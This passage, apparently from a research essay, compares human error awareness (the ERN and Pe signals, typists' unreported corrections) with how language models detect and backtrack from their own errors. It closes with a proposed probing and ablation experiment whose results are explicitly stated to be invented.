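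*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* argues for the comparison with awareness. People sometimes cannot recall a name but know at once that a suggested name is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues propose that, in a language model, producing an answer is like recall and evaluating the finished answer is like recognition. This would explain how Gemma could reject an answer to which it had assigned the highest probability. Rejecting a wrong answer also led Gemma to change it 97% of the time.

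They also tried to rule out that the verdict only reflected how hard the question was. The direction in the hidden states that best predicted the verdict was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted how reliably Gemma could answer the question (a cosine similarity of 0.007). This is encouraging, but scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, so difficulty may still contribute to the verdict.

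Two large open models also resembled the people who knew they had made an error without knowing the right response. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), the models could detect that researchers had added a concept to their hidden states but could not identify it. Their guesses tended to be concrete and ordinary, such as an apple.

This case is weakest in the step from Gemma's verdicts to backtracking. Gemma did no written reasoning and judged its answers only when asked. Kumaran and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning models have learned to act on the same kind of signal partway through their reasoning, but no one has shown that a reasoning model relies on such a signal when it writes "that is wrong."

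Showing that backtracking helps a model would not show that the model is aware of its errors. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change of strategy as an "aha" moment only if earlier versions of the model kept failing on the problem and rarely changed strategy. Solutions with the change must also be correct more often than solutions overall. These conditions exclude empty uses of "wait", but unaware correction could still meet them, since the typists' unreported repairs succeeded more often than their reported ones.

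### The case that the human division does not fit

*Position* (2025), which urges researchers to stop treating chains of thought as human-like thinking, argues that models may not use expressions such as "hmm" and "aha!" "for anywhere near the same purposes that humans use them for". On this view, DeepSeek's "aha moment" is text that helps the model reach an answer and happens to look like a person's rough notes, so the human distinction between aware recognition and unaware correction does not apply to it.

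Backtracking markers such as "wait" come mostly from training data and have more than one use, as *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* also found. The signal most closely tied to backtracking seems to reflect general doubt, which doesn't fit well under either error awareness or implicit error detection.

The argument gives strong reason not to take the words at face value, but it mainly concerns the words. Whatever "aha" means, researchers can still ask whether a model's hidden states differ after an error and whether that difference affects its corrections and verdicts.

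A blurred line between aware and unaware errors in a model would not rule out the distinction, because the line is blurred in people too. Steinhauser and Yeung moved many errors from "unaware" to "aware" just by changing the penalties.

### A report that is also an input

The order of events is a more serious difference. People can correct an error before reporting it, as Pinet and Nozari's typists did, so the report cannot affect the correction. When a model writes "that is wrong" in its chain of thought, the sentence becomes input to every later step. It may report a judgment, but it can also cause the correction that follows.

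The words can have this effect even when they don't reflect an error the model has detected. Tsui inserted "Wait" after errors planted in ordinary models' answers. These models correct the user's errors more often than errors in their own answers, and adding "Wait" reduced that gap by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui traces the gap to training data. In five collections of examples used to train ordinary models, the typical example contained no correction words. In two collections of reasoning examples, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the gap by 76%. Models may therefore learn to write the correction word and to act on it from the same examples, which would make it hard to separate reporting an error from repairing it.

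*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that stops models from writing common reflection words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The paper reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance. This suggests that models can often do without these particular words. It does not show that they can correct themselves without writing anything, because they could still check their work in other words.

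People can also be influenced by their own error reports. Someone who mutters "no, that's wrong" while working through a long sum hears the remark and may act on it. But psychologists can easily design tasks in which the report comes too late to affect the response, whereas in a chain of thought the report is by default part of the text the model uses to reach its answer.

Researchers can test a model's ability to report an error separately from its ability to correct one, in a way that is impossible with people. They can stop the model after a step and make two copies of the conversation. In one copy they ask whether the step was right, and in the other they let the model continue without the question. The model's answer in the first copy cannot influence any correction in the second.

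### Is a probe only the researcher's instrument?

One could object that finding information in a model with a probe does not show that the model uses it. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and the fitted probe may rely on a pattern that has no effect on the model's output.

The same objection applies to the ERN. Nobody perceives their own ERN, and researchers find it only by sorting trials into errors and correct responses. Averaging trials is less likely to pick out a pattern the system doesn't use than fitting a probe is, but some measures of models, such as the value axis, are also differences between averages.

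Yuan and colleagues compare their probe to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but cannot cure it. This comparison does not support their conclusion that the signal has no causal role. The fever that a thermometer measures still affects the patient. Likewise, the model might use the signal that the probe measures, even though the probe itself is outside the model.

Testing whether a model uses an internal signal requires changing its hidden state. Steering and patching give reasonable evidence that models use two such signals, the value axis in backtracking and the signal behind Gemma's verdicts. A probe could also predict those verdicts from positions that had no effect on them, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

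Whenever Goel and colleagues' probe flagged an error, their software sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Because the software acted on the signal, the result does not show that the model would have done so itself.

By this standard, the evidence about the ERN is incomplete too. Researchers cannot remove the ERN from a healthy person and leave everything else unchanged. The patients with damage to the rostral ACC are the closest case, and they could still report their errors. In this respect, researchers have better evidence about how models use some of their signals than about how people use the ERN.

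### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal, and its results are invented. It adapts the masked-target task, in which people could recognise some errors without knowing the right response.

The model solves puzzles about three boxes, A, B and C. A clue identifies the box that contains a prize. Another box has a sticker, and the instructions state that the prize is never in the box with the sticker. The prompt repeats that box's letter many times to tempt the model to choose it, as the distracting letters tempted people. In a third of the puzzles, meaningless characters replace the clue.

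The model must answer with a single letter and may then continue writing. If it chooses the box with the sticker when there is no clue, it can work out that it is wrong, but not which of the other boxes is right. If it chooses one of the others, it has an even chance of being right but cannot tell whether it is. Researchers could run the same puzzle with each letter in turn, so that a difference in hidden states could not come from the puzzle's difficulty. They should then focus on puzzles where the sticker's letter was the model's own first choice.

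In the experiment by Dumsky and colleagues, the Pe was 2.43 microvolts after errors that people could recognise and 1.54 after guesses. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that the Pe may grow with the probability of an error, which was 100% for the recognisable errors and 50% for the guesses. If a model has a similar signal, that signal should also be larger after the model chooses the sticker's box than after it guesses.

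Researchers would use puzzles with a readable clue to look for an early signal at the answer letter. They would also look for a later signal at the line break after that letter. They would then make two copies of each conversation. In one, they would ask the model whether its answer was correct, wrong or uncertain. In the other, they would let the model continue and count how often it changed its letter. Changing the letter would make sense even without a clue, because it would raise the chance of being right from zero to one half.

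The next step would be to separately remove the early signal, remove the later signal, and prevent the model from writing words such as "wait" and "wrong". As a control, researchers would remove a random direction of the same size. They would also need to remove any copies of a signal at neighbouring positions, because removing the information only at the line break made no difference in Gemma.

Suppose that the model chooses the sticker's box in 100 puzzles without a clue. These results would favour the three positions:

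| | Unaware correction | Aware recognition | Human division does not fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors reported when asked | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Reported after removing the later signal | 10 | 12 | 78 |
| Answers changed | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Changed after removing the later signal | 15 | 15 | 68 |
| Changed after blocking the words | 68 | 60 | 15 |

In the first column, the signal leads to corrections but hardly ever to reports, as with the typists. In the second, both reports and corrections depend on the signal, and the model still makes most corrections when it cannot write words such as "that is wrong". In the third, neither depends on the signal, and most corrections disappear when the model cannot write those words. Writing them would then be part of how the model judges that it has made an error, so it would make little sense to ask whether it had been aware of the error beforehand.

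The third result would be the hardest to establish, because removing the wrong signal would also have no effect. Researchers would have to check that a newly trained probe could no longer find the signal and that the same removal changed some other behaviour.

They would also need to count how often the model called its guesses wrong. Suppose it reports 80% of its errors and calls 5% of its guesses wrong, which gives a d' of about 2.5. If removing the later signal lowered these rates to 40% and 0.5%, d' would still be about 2.3. The model would have become more reluctant to report errors but would be almost as good at recognising them. If it instead reported only 12% of its errors and still called 5% of its guesses wrong, d' would be about 0.5, and the model would have lost most of the information.

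Removing the early signal would test whether models have two separate systems. Suppose a model normally reports 85% of its errors when the clue is readable and 80% when it is missing. If removing the signal lowered the rate to 60% when the clue is readable but left it at 80% when the clue is missing, the signal would contribute to reports when the model has the information to identify the right answer but would not be necessary for them. The two-system view of human error monitoring allows this result. If both rates fell to 20%, the model would seem to rely on a single signal in both cases.
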